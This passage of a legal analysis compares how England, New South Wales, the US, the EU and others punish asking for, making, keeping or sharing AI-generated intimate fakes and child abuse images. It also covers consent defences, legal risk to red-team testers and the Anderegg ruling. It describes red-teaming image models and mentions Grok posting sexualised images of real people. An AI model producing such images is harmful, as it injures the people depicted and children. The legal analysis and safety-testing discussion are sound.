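The table covers cases where the user knew what he was asking for, any adult shown had not consented, and no defence applies. "Refused" means the system stopped the prompt before generating an image. The child material is a realistic image that would be indecent under English law and obscene under American law.

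| What happens to the prompt | Adult image, England and Wales | Child material, England and Wales | Adult image, US federal law | Child material, US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Creation offence, and perhaps the request offence | Making a pseudo-photograph | No offence aimed at asking or making; publishing is a crime | Producing or receiving an obscene image |
| Refused | A crime only if the prompt is a request to a person | Attempted making | No offence aimed at asking | Attempted production or receipt, and perhaps solicitation |
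| Answered with a harmless image | Same as a refusal | Attempted making | No offence aimed at asking | Attempted production or receipt, and perhaps solicitation |

The outcome in the last row is common, as OpenAI's safety test showed. A user who receives a harmless picture is in the same legal position as a user who receives a refusal, because both had the same intention when they sent the prompt.

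The substitute must be harmless, though. If a user asks for a nude of a colleague and the system compromises by showing her in her underwear, English law still treats the result as an intimate image. The user intended to create an intimate image and now has one, so the creation offence is probably complete. A user who asks for an innocent picture and receives an unlawful one has not intentionally created or requested an intimate image. If the picture shows a child, the reasoning in Smith's case protects him as long as he did not know that an indecent image was likely. That protection weakens if he sends the same prompt again after seeing what it produces.

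## What different countries punish: asking, making, keeping or sharing

In England and Wales, a man who asks a friend to make a fake nude of a colleague commits a crime before the friend has done anything. In most other places with laws against such images, there is no specific crime until one of them makes the picture or, in some places, publishes it. The table shows the earliest act that each of six laws expressly punishes when the image is a sexual fake of a real adult. It omits threats, which several of these laws also cover.

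| Place | Earliest act the law names | Longest prison term for that act |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Asking | Six months |
| New South Wales | Making | Three years |
| South Korea | Making | Seven years |
| Australia (federal) | Sharing | Six years, or seven if the sharer also made the image |
| United States (federal) | Publishing | Two years |
| European Union (2024 directive) | Making and then publishing | Each country decides, but the maximum must be at least one year |

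Laws on sexual images of children usually punish making and keeping the images as well as sharing them, and many also cover images of children who do not exist.

### Asking

Among these places, only England and Wales appear to have an offence of asking for a fake intimate image of an adult. The offence does not extend to Scotland or Northern Ireland, and no Australian state appears to have copied it. New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* became law three months after the English Act and covers making, sharing and threatening, but not asking.

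More countries criminalise requests for child abuse material. Australia's federal Criminal Code sets a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison for using the internet or a phone to solicit such material, including material depicting someone who only appears to be under 18. The American solicitation offence that the Supreme Court upheld in *Williams* is similar. Under both laws, it is unclear whether prompting software counts as soliciting.

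A place without a request offence may still punish a refused prompt as an attempt. In New South Wales, the Crimes Act sets the same maximum penalty for attempting any offence in the Act as for committing it, and making a fake intimate image is now one of those offences. A man in Sydney whose prompt for a nude of his neighbour is refused could therefore face up to three years in prison, if the prosecution proved that he was trying to create the image. In England, which has a request offence, he would face at most six months, and only if a court decided that his prompt was a request to a person. No court in New South Wales appears to have ruled on a refused prompt.

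### Making

The New South Wales Act covers intimate fakes made by altering a picture of a real person or by generating a "simulated person" from nothing. A simulated person counts only if the image is expressly presented as showing an identifiable real person, or looks so much like one that someone who knew them would think it genuine. According to Criminal Defence Lawyers, an Australian law firm, the government chose this wording to stop defendants from dismissing the resemblance as a coincidence. The offence does not cover a nude of an adult who resembles nobody in particular, and English law generally doesn't either.

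Unlike the English offences, the Act also covers sound. A person who clones a former partner's voice and generates a sexual recording commits the same offence as someone who generates a sexual picture. The offence requires that the maker knew the real person did not consent, or was reckless about whether they did. If the accused is under 16, as a pupil who targets a classmate often will be, the case can go ahead only with the approval of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

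Threatening to make such material also carries three years if the person intends the victim to fear that they will carry out the threat. Like the English request offence, this part of the law can apply even if no image is ever made.

The Act left its starting date to a later proclamation, but Criminal Defence Lawyers treats the new offences as current law. State law already made it a crime to share, without the person's consent, a real picture altered to look intimate, but it did not cover images generated entirely by AI.

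Victoria criminalised making fake intimate images of adults before New South Wales did. South Australia followed with an offence that Countryman's *Private school graduate admits deepfake offence* dates to late 2025. Stevens's *Artificially generated content* summarises the offence as covering creating and distributing "humiliating, degrading, or invasive" fakes. That description seems broad enough to include some images that are not sexual.

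In the United States, making a fake nude of an adult is mainly a matter of state law. Texas, for instance, punishes both producing and distributing sexual deepfakes without consent. Since 2023, most states have rewritten their laws on sexual images of children to cover computer-made material. California's changes took effect in January 2025. The state laws differ on whether they cover images of invented children as well as real ones.

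### Keeping and viewing

Few countries punish a person just for having a fake nude of an adult. In England, for example, a man who keeps one that a friend sent him without being asked has not committed the offences of creating or requesting it, and he commits the sharing offence only if he passes it on.

In September 2024, after reports that Telegram groups were trading sexual deepfakes of students and teachers, South Korea's National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The same amendments raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years and removed the requirement that the maker intended to distribute them.

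The argument for punishing viewers is that their demand keeps such groups going. Possession is also easier to prove than authorship, because the police only have to find the file and show that the owner knew what it was. But people in a group chat may see an image they never wanted, so the fairness of punishing viewers depends largely on how carefully courts examine what they knew.

English law also punishes viewing indecent images of children, though it has no separate viewing offence, because a person who deliberately brings such an image up on a screen "makes" it. Texas went further on invented children in September 2025, when it became a crime there to possess obscene material that appears to show a child, whether the child is real, a cartoon or AI-generated.

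### Sharing

Australia's federal offence, which dates from 2024, applies to anyone who uses a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material showing an adult without that person's consent. It covers both real and fake images. According to Criminal Defence Lawyers, a person who makes a fake but never sends it does not commit this offence. Someone who sends a fake they made faces a higher maximum sentence than someone who sends one they did not make.

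The first person prosecuted under this law was William Yeates, an Adelaide law student who was 18 when he committed the crimes. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that he copied photographs from a teenager's social media account, used AI to turn them into sexual images and videos, and posted these on X and another site with offensive captions. One of the originals was her school graduation photograph, which she first saw on a pornographic website. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to two counts of creating sexual material that was then transmitted without consent. He also admitted two counts of using a phone or internet service to harass or offend, and one of publishing personal data.

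On 27 October Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months in prison, but suspended the whole term on condition that he enter a three-year good behaviour bond. She considered the offending particularly serious because he had put the material online, where it could reach a very large audience and stay available indefinitely. She also gave weight to the disproportionate effect of this kind of crime on women and girls, and to the harm done to the victim, who still needs psychological support. The mitigating factors were his age, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses, treatment, clean record and good prospects of rehabilitation. He must pay the victim's medical expenses and forfeit a phone and a laptop.

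IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports in its headline that the judge found "no malicious motive". The prosecution did not have to prove a motive, but a judge can consider one in sentencing. Publication was much of what made this case serious, so the case offers little guidance on sentencing someone who made an image and kept it, or who only asked for one.

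Other early sentences vary. In May 2026 a New Zealand court gave a 21-year-old man 24 months of intensive supervision for sharing fake pornographic images made from pictures he had taken from four young women's social media accounts (Higgins, 2026, *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images*). A Brisbane man who made fake nudes was jailed, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026), but his victims included girls as well as women, so the cases are not directly comparable.

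The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This includes fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and the Act excludes matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. More serious material showing children falls under older federal laws on child pornography and obscenity.

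Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host their users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty fits a social network much better than a private image generator, which may have no public posts to take down.

The European Union took a similar approach to adult images in its 2024 directive on violence against women. The directive sets a minimum that each member state must put into its own criminal law by 14 June 2027. It covers people who make or alter sexual material of someone without consent and then make it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The minimum does not cover a person who makes such an image and shows it to nobody, although a member state can choose to punish that too.

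### The EU's revised law on child sexual abuse

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who do not exist, and it requires member states to punish attempts to produce them. A refused prompt for such an image can therefore already be a crime in an EU country if the national courts accept that sending the prompt was an attempt. But the directive lets each country exempt synthetic material that someone makes and keeps for private use, provided that no images of real children were used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading.

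On 22 June 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a replacement directive. Its new offences include using technology to generate abuse images and deepfakes, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026). People who design or distribute AI systems for that purpose will face up to two years in prison, according to The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) reports that the deal also criminalises possession of AI-generated abuse material. Jeroen Lenaers, Parliament's lead negotiator, said in the European Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse* that the law would treat lifelike AI material like real material.

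The main points listed in EUbusiness include no offence of asking for a synthetic image. The closest provision, on soliciting sexual abuse, appears in the automated tracker BILL's outline of the proposal, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*. It targets people who seek live-streamed abuse of real children. The outline also includes rules on incitement and attempt, so prosecuting someone for a prompt that an AI refused will probably still mean charging them with attempted production.

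The directive does not appear to have become law by the start of December 2026. A parliamentary committee approved the deal on 4 November, according to BILL, but the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list it among the main votes in late November. Member states would have three years after formal adoption to change their laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* (2026), so some may not apply the new rules until around the end of 2029.

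### Written guidance and chatbot answers

A text-only chatbot can explain how to make an unlawful picture, even though it cannot produce one. A UK offence could apply to the explanation. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The original offence covered guidance on taking indecent photographs of real children but excluded pseudo-photographs, so a guide to making abuse images with AI could fall outside it.

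The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes that gap by adding guidance about "creating CSA images" (child sexual abuse images), including drawings and other images that would not pass as photographs. It also gives Scotland its own offence, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Neither provision was in force by late August 2026.

The Scottish offence defines an item as anything in which information of any kind is recorded, so a saved chatbot answer would easily qualify. It is less certain that a user possesses an answer stored only in a chat history on the company's server, although being able to reopen or delete it suggests that the user controls it.

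A person has a defence if he proves he had a legitimate reason for having the item, which should protect a police officer or a child-safety researcher. Someone who receives guidance without asking for it also has a defence if he does not keep it for an unreasonable time. A chatbot user can rarely rely on this second defence, because the chatbot produced the guidance in response to his question. If he asked something innocent and the answer included the guidance anyway, he could argue that he had not requested it.

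If the chatbot refuses, the user has no guidance to possess. He might still be guilty of attempting to possess it, since the Crown Court can try the full offence.

The company may also have the text on its servers. The Scottish provisions protect internet companies that carry or store information "provided by a user", but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so this protection does not clearly apply. The company could instead prove that nobody there had read the answer and that it had no reason to suspect what the answer contained. That defence becomes difficult once a classifier has flagged the conversation. The company would probably have a legitimate reason if it then kept the conversation as evidence for the police.

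The EU's revised directive will also criminalise instruction manuals for child sexual abuse. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) refers to producing, possessing or disseminating them. In a separate negotiation, the Council of the EU described handbooks on how to "find, groom and abuse children". Neither description mentions guidance on making synthetic images, so the EU offence may be narrower than the British one in this respect.

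### One service in many countries

For sexual images of children, a company gains almost nothing by adjusting its refusals to each country. Making realistic abuse images is a serious crime in nearly every large market, and the remaining legal differences mostly concern drawings and invented children. A single ban is simpler and spares the company from judging whether a child is real.

Companies have more room to vary their rules by country for sexual images of adults, and X took this approach when it promised to block some images of real people wherever they are illegal. But a company usually infers a user's location from an internet address, which can be wrong, and a user can make an image in one country and publish it in another. Varying the rules also gains a company little. Where only publishing is a crime, a service could in theory let users make private fakes of people who have not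 consented, but few mainstream companies would want to defend that, and they could not stop users from posting the results. If the service itself posts the image, as Grok did on X, the company may be the publisher.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere would mainly disadvantage adults who have agreed to an image, because they still could not get one made. A company would also have to combine several definitions instead of choosing one country's law. For example, New South Wales law covers cloned voices but English law does not, and South Australian law may cover a degrading picture without nudity.

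What a company tells users should still depend on where those users are. In London, it can accurately warn them that asking for a fake nude of a colleague may itself be a crime. That warning would misstate federal law for users in Ohio, although publishing the image there could lead to two years in prison.

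## Consent, reasonable excuse and permission to test

A person charged under section 66F in England and Wales with requesting a fake intimate image of an adult has two main answers. He can say that the adult consented to the request, or that he reasonably believed so, and the prosecution must then prove otherwise. He can also say that he had a reasonable excuse, but he must prove that himself. People such as reporters and safety testers may need to rely on this excuse, and no court appears to have decided what it covers.

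### Consent to the request

Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. A woman who posts swimwear photographs of herself, or even sells nude ones, has not thereby agreed to let strangers ask for fakes of her.

Consent under section 66F depends partly on who receives the request, so it may not cover a request to someone else. Suppose a woman tells her boyfriend that he may try one app. If the app refuses and he sends her photograph to a man on a forum instead, he no longer has her consent. A general consent would avoid this problem, but it still covers only what she agreed to. If an actress's contract lets a studio commission synthetic nude scenes of her, that consent does not cover requests made by her fans.

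The person depicted can also withdraw consent after the request but before the image is made. If she lets a friend commission a nude of her from a digital artist and then changes her mind before the work starts, the friend's request was lawful when he made it. The artist commits the creation offence if he goes ahead after she has told him to stop.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not oblige a requester to check that the woman consents, but a court will take into account whether he did when deciding if his belief in her consent was reasonable. A man whose wife has often asked him to make such pictures may reasonably assume that she would agree to another. One who could have messaged the woman will have to explain why he didn't. Another person's word is weak evidence, because a forum user who posts a woman's photograph and says she is happy for people to join in may be lying. Ticking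 a box in an app to confirm that he has permission does not help the requester either, because he learns nothing about her wishes by doing so.

### What might excuse a request

The Act does not define a reasonable excuse or give examples. The accused must prove that he more likely than not had one. A defendant might challenge this rule, known as a reverse burden, as incompatible with a fair trial. Ministers must review how the defence works for both creating and requesting, and report to Parliament by 5 February 2028. Unless prosecutions become much more common, they will have few cases to study.

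A lack of malice is unlikely to be a reasonable excuse. Parliament rejected a test based on motive, and allowing defendants to excuse themselves by proving that they were only curious or joking would in effect restore that test.

*Atkins v DPP*, the case about saved and cached images of children, hints at how courts may treat better reasons. Atkins was a university lecturer who said he was doing research. The law allows people to possess such images for a "legitimate reason", and the court asked whether a defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to having the material. It added that courts could be sceptical. If magistrates take the same approach to section 66F, they will ask whether the accused could have achieved his purpose with a consenting person's help.

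A journalist can usually test whether a chatbot will undress women in photographs without committing an offence. She can upload a photograph of herself, because section 66F covers only images of "another person", or one of a colleague who has agreed. If she tests Grok in a public thread on X, the colleague must also have agreed to the request being public. She needs a reasonable excuse only when she can't use a volunteer, for example if she is checking whether a service blocks fakes of a named politician. Her excuse would be stronger if she sent as few prompts as possible, recorded why she sent them and published none of the results.

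For the same reason, a victim who puts her own photograph into an app to show the police or a reporter what somebody did to her does not need a reasonable excuse. A friend who does it for her has her consent. But if the victim is 17, both of them risk prosecution, because the law against making indecent images of children has no exception for pictures of oneself and applies even if she consents.

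It is less clear whether satire counts as a reasonable excuse. A cartoon of a naked prime minister is outside the offence, but someone who asks for a photorealistic version needs an excuse. A prosecutor could argue that a cartoon would have made the same political point. The defence might answer that realism was part of the joke, or that the picture concerned something the politician had done. Section 66F, unlike the US Take It Down Act, has no exclusion for matters of public concern, so the satirist would have to persuade magistrates that the excuse was reasonable in that case.

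An artist who wants to make a realistic nude of a living person can normally ask for that person's consent, and artistic merit seems a poor reason for ignoring a refusal. A reasonable excuse might matter more if the subject is dead. The Act does not specify whether a dead person counts as "another person", and if they do, nobody can obtain their consent.

New South Wales gives its courts more guidance. Its Crimes Act excuses conduct for a genuine medical or scientific purpose, for law enforcement or for legal proceedings. It also excuses conduct that a reasonable person would consider acceptable, given matters such as the content of the image and the effect on the victim's privacy. The state's 2025 Act extended these exceptions to making fakes. In England, the offence of supplying an image generator for adult fakes has specific defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and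 Ofcom, but section 66F does not. A police officer who has to send a test prompt about a real person must therefore rely on reasonable excuse, and would probably succeed.

### Requesters under 18

Children in England and Wales can face prosecution from the age of ten, and section 66F sets no higher minimum age. A boy of 15 who asks for a fake nude of his teacher can commit the offence. If he asks for one of a girl in his class, the more serious law on CSAM applies instead of section 66F, because the image would show a child.

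Even with enough evidence, prosecutors must decide whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and the Code for Crown Prosecutors tells them to consider a young suspect's age, maturity and welfare. The police can also deal with a child outside court, for example through a youth caution. When teenagers exchange nude pictures of themselves, police forces often record that further action would not be in the public interest. They reserve that outcome for cases without exploitation or malice, so a boy who made a fake image to humiliate a classmate would not obviously qualify. A boy who typed a single prompt out of curiosity and got a refusal would have a stronger case.

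In New South Wales, the police normally start criminal cases themselves, but the Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any case against a child under 16. This means that one office, rather than the local station, decides whether to prosecute, and it can treat similar pupils alike. The rule does not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Director's consent for any prosecution over pornographic images of strangulation, whatever the suspect's age. It did not add that requirement to section 66F, where the suspects are likely to include many more schoolchildren.

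Most pupils will have heard little about this. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) found that most American schools were not talking to students about the risks of "nudify" apps or training staff to respond when students used them to make fakes.

### Why testing can be a crime

Developers red-team their systems, attacking them as a hostile user would to find weaknesses. Testing for most dangers is lawful. A tester who persuades a chatbot to write a convincing fraudulent email has done nothing wrong if she doesn't send it to anyone. But if she tests whether an image generator will produce CSAM and it does, she has made an illegal image.

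A tester still faces some legal risk if the system refuses. If she hoped it would refuse, she can argue that she never intended to make an image, so she did not attempt the crime. The prosecution could reply that she intended to get one if the safeguards failed. English law has a defence for people who need to make an image of this kind to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a developer could say that its tests prevent crime. But the maximum sentence is ten years, so few company lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

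Ministers accepted that testers faced legal risk. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told peers in November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from the same month, said that companies were legally blocked from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Parliament had already passed the reasonable excuse defence for adult images, but the government evidently did not think testers could safely rely on it.

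A company can lawfully test for sexual images of adults much more easily than for CSAM, because it can use photographs of staff who have agreed or realistic images of people who do not exist. Consent cannot make a test for CSAM lawful, so the tester needs permission from the state.

Very few organisations have permission to test whether an AI model can produce child abuse images. Kale and colleagues describe what each type of organisation can do, mainly from an American perspective. AI developers understand the models best, but they cannot run these tests. They can use hashes (digital fingerprints that identify known abuse images) but generally cannot see the images or train a model on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold the images and use them to train detection software, but they cannot generate new ones, so they cannot test directly whether a model produces them. Only law enforcement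 can do all of these things, and it may lack the money or technical skill to test models well.

### The UK testing defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers. The defence covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, and investigating whether someone built or adapted it to do so. An authorised company could therefore test its own general-purpose model, and an authorised investigator could examine one that offenders had modified.

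The original bill covered tests for CSAM only. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and other forms of child abuse, such as advice on grooming. For England and Wales, the final list of offences includes:

- making, possessing or sharing indecent images of children
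- possessing a CSAM image generator or a paedophile manual
- creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult, and the basic offence of sharing an intimate image

The list covers sharing because a tester may have to show colleagues what a model produced. It leaves out the offence of making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images of adults, which has its own defences. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists.

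The Act does not say who can qualify. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet refers only to "relevant organisations", while Lord Hanson mentioned technology companies and public safety bodies. The UK Government memorandum says ministers could authorise staff in their own departments. Academics are eligible in principle, but ministers can charge fees to recover the cost of authorising and supervising testers, which could deter a small university group.

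Authorisations can carry conditions. Ministers can vary those conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaching a condition a crime punishable only by a fine. The regulations will need to settle what else happens to a tester who breaches one, which a company would want to know before applying. For instance, if she keeps an image for longer than her authorisation allows, she might face only the fine, or she might lose the defence and face prosecution for possessing the image.

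Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but individual authorisations need no vote. Ministers must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers. The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026. It protects nobody until ministers have made regulations and authorised a tester under them, and it is unclear whether they had done either by December 2026.

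### Testers in the United States

American testers have no comparable federal protection. Federal law has a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three obscene images of minors and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but it does not cover producing such images. Some states protect testers under their own laws. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports, for example, that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM. However, a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law.

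Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect testers from prosecution if they met certain conditions. She told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits. The Justice Department could act sooner by promising not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith research into computer security. But a later administration could withdraw such a promise or an executive order. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for the whole industry.

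Offenders might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn would protect only people whom a company employs or has under contract. That would make impostors easier to catch, but it would leave out independent researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour of their own, partly because companies' rules forbid outsiders from trying to bypass their models' safeguards. The British system could accommodate outsiders more easily because ministers can approve testers individually.

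Pfefferkorn made the case again in The New York Times after the Grok scandal, where, according to Newser, she called for immediate congressional hearings and a safe harbour. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her as writing that current laws fail to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing. That may be true of images of children, but it explains little of what Grok did, because most of the sexualised pictures showed adults, and xAI could have tested for those lawfully with photographs of consenting staff.

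OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to clarify when an attempt to produce CSAM is a crime and to create a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM. The two requests belong together because a law that more clearly punishes failed prompts also more clearly covers testers whose prompts fail.

Congress does not appear to have passed any protection for testers. The closest recent bill, the US Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, but it does not deal with testing AI models. It moved to the House of Representatives in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

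### How companies test indirectly

Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, promised in 2024 to follow child-safety principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. They can't lawfully do this by trying to make a model produce the material. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test harmless stand-ins instead and others avoid such testing altogether. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for CSAM, but did not explain how.

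Stand-ins can help researchers learn what a model might be able to do, as the experiment with blond people in glasses showed. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about similar preliminary work in which her team removed about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

A stand-in is much less informative about safeguards. A request for a picture of a child in glasses gives a model nothing to refuse, so the test cannot show how often the model would refuse an abusive request. Developers can partly solve this by testing the parts of a system separately. If a filter checks each prompt before the generator receives it, they can disconnect the generator and see which prompts the filter stops, with no risk of producing an image. They still won't know what the generator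 would have produced from the prompts that got through.

Another option is to work with an organisation that can lawfully handle the material, but this is slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of Thorn's models underperforms, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. Thorn would do more of its own red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

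Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry body, accepts that these legal limits reduce what tests can reveal. It also warns against judging a company by its number of failures, since 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million. A company that tests harder will usually find more failures, and if the public punishes it for reporting them, it has a reason to test less.

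Even a careful test can produce an illegal image by accident. The Tech Coalition advises companies to decide in advance what staff should do when that happens, and says companies must report the image to NCMEC or the relevant authority. It has created a standard form for reporting that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so investigators can deal with the report more quickly.

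## Free speech, privacy and fair-trial limits

On 25 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that Steven Anderegg has a constitutional right to keep obscene AI-generated images of children at home if they depict no real child. He can still stand trial for producing such images. If that distinction survives, the US government cannot punish him for keeping such images at home but may be able to punish him for asking software to make them.

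English law gives nobody a right to keep fake intimate images. The limits on request offences in England and Wales come mainly from the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention probably allows Parliament to punish requests for them, but it restricts how vaguely Parliament can define the crime and what Parliament can require the accused to prove.

### How American law separates real children from invented ones

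The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect obscenity. Courts identify obscenity by the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), whose three parts are prurient appeal, patent offensiveness and a lack of serious value. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) explains that jurors apply their own community's standards to the first two parts but not to the third. A novel therefore doesn't lose its protection just because a conservative town sees no merit in it.

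The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Court overturned the conviction because the government cannot dictate what a man reads or watches "sitting alone in his own house". The films were still obscene, and he would have had no right to sell them. The Court held in later cases that people have no right to import obscene material either, even for private use.

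In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court let states ban sexual pictures of real children whether or not they are obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court rejected that argument because Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploits children rather than control Osborne's thoughts.

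In 1996 Congress banned images that appear to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the image was not obscene and involved no real child. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It reasoned that the main justification in *Ferber* and *Osborne* does not apply when no child is abused to make the image. But it said the government might succeed if it showed a much stronger and more direct link between such images and abuse.

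The 2002 decision did not cover innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, because nobody had challenged that part of the law. Several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2014 but upheld a man's conviction because of the harm to the child whose face he had used. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI, treating faked pornography of real teenage girls as unprotected speech but some AI-generated images of invented children as protected.

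Congress responded to the Court in 2003 with section 1466A, which covers obscene images of minors even if the minors aren't real. The Senate committee behind the bill thought realistic images made wholly by computer would remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, according to the report that Hall and Carpenter quote, but twenty years later anyone with a decent laptop could make them.

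### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor. According to the Seventh Circuit's opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full, the user told the minor that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, devices in his home contained more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many showing children in sexual conduct.

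Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a child under 16. The Justice Department put the maximum sentence on all four counts at 70 years. The first count in its *Sealed Indictment* (2024) alleges that he both produced and attempted to produce an obscene image. Prosecutors could use the same attempt wording against someone whose prompt produced no such image.

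Anderegg argued that he had a right to produce and to possess obscene material at home. In 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge but not the others. Only the government appealed, so the Seventh Circuit did not consider whether there is a right to produce it.

The government conceded that the charged images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one, so *Osborne* did not directly apply. The government also conceded that the possession charge rested solely on the defendant's having the images at home.

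The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply to the defendant because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material showing adults, but the court read that decision as depending on where the films were, not on what they showed.

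That left the question of whether protecting children was a strong enough reason to override *Stanley*. The government offered four arguments, and the court found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002:

- Offenders can use virtual images to groom children. The Supreme Court's answer was that the government can't ban material for adults because a child might see it.
- The images may make abuse seem normal. The Supreme Court did not accept a mere tendency to encourage crime as a reason for a ban.
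- A ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Supreme Court found this implausible, because producers who could sell convincing fakes would have little reason to risk prison by abusing children.
- Prosecutors increasingly struggle to prove that a child in a picture is real. The Supreme Court had refused to let the government suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

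The judges admitted to "some misgivings", but a lower court has to follow the Supreme Court even when technology has changed. They also criticised the government for repeating its old arguments instead of offering the stronger evidence the Supreme Court had invited in 2002.

Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, added a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. He recalled that Justice Thomas had written in 2002 that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real images were real, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some virtual ones. Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones. But the record in Anderegg's case contained too little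 evidence to decide this.

The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It concerns only Anderegg's circumstances, and the possession law otherwise remains in force. The government had until 23 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless it obtained an extension. No further appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

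### Seaton and the difference between keeping and receiving

Ten months before *Anderegg*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld Eddie Seaton's conviction over three anime images. It reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional, and did not mention *Stanley*.

The two rulings are probably consistent, although they appear to conflict. A jury convicted Seaton of *receiving* the images, and *Stanley* does not protect receiving obscene material from someone else. The Eighth Circuit had also rejected a challenge to the possession law in 2019, but that defendant challenged the law as a whole, while Anderegg challenged only its use against him. A defendant in Arkansas still can't count on the Eighth Circuit to follow *Anderegg*.

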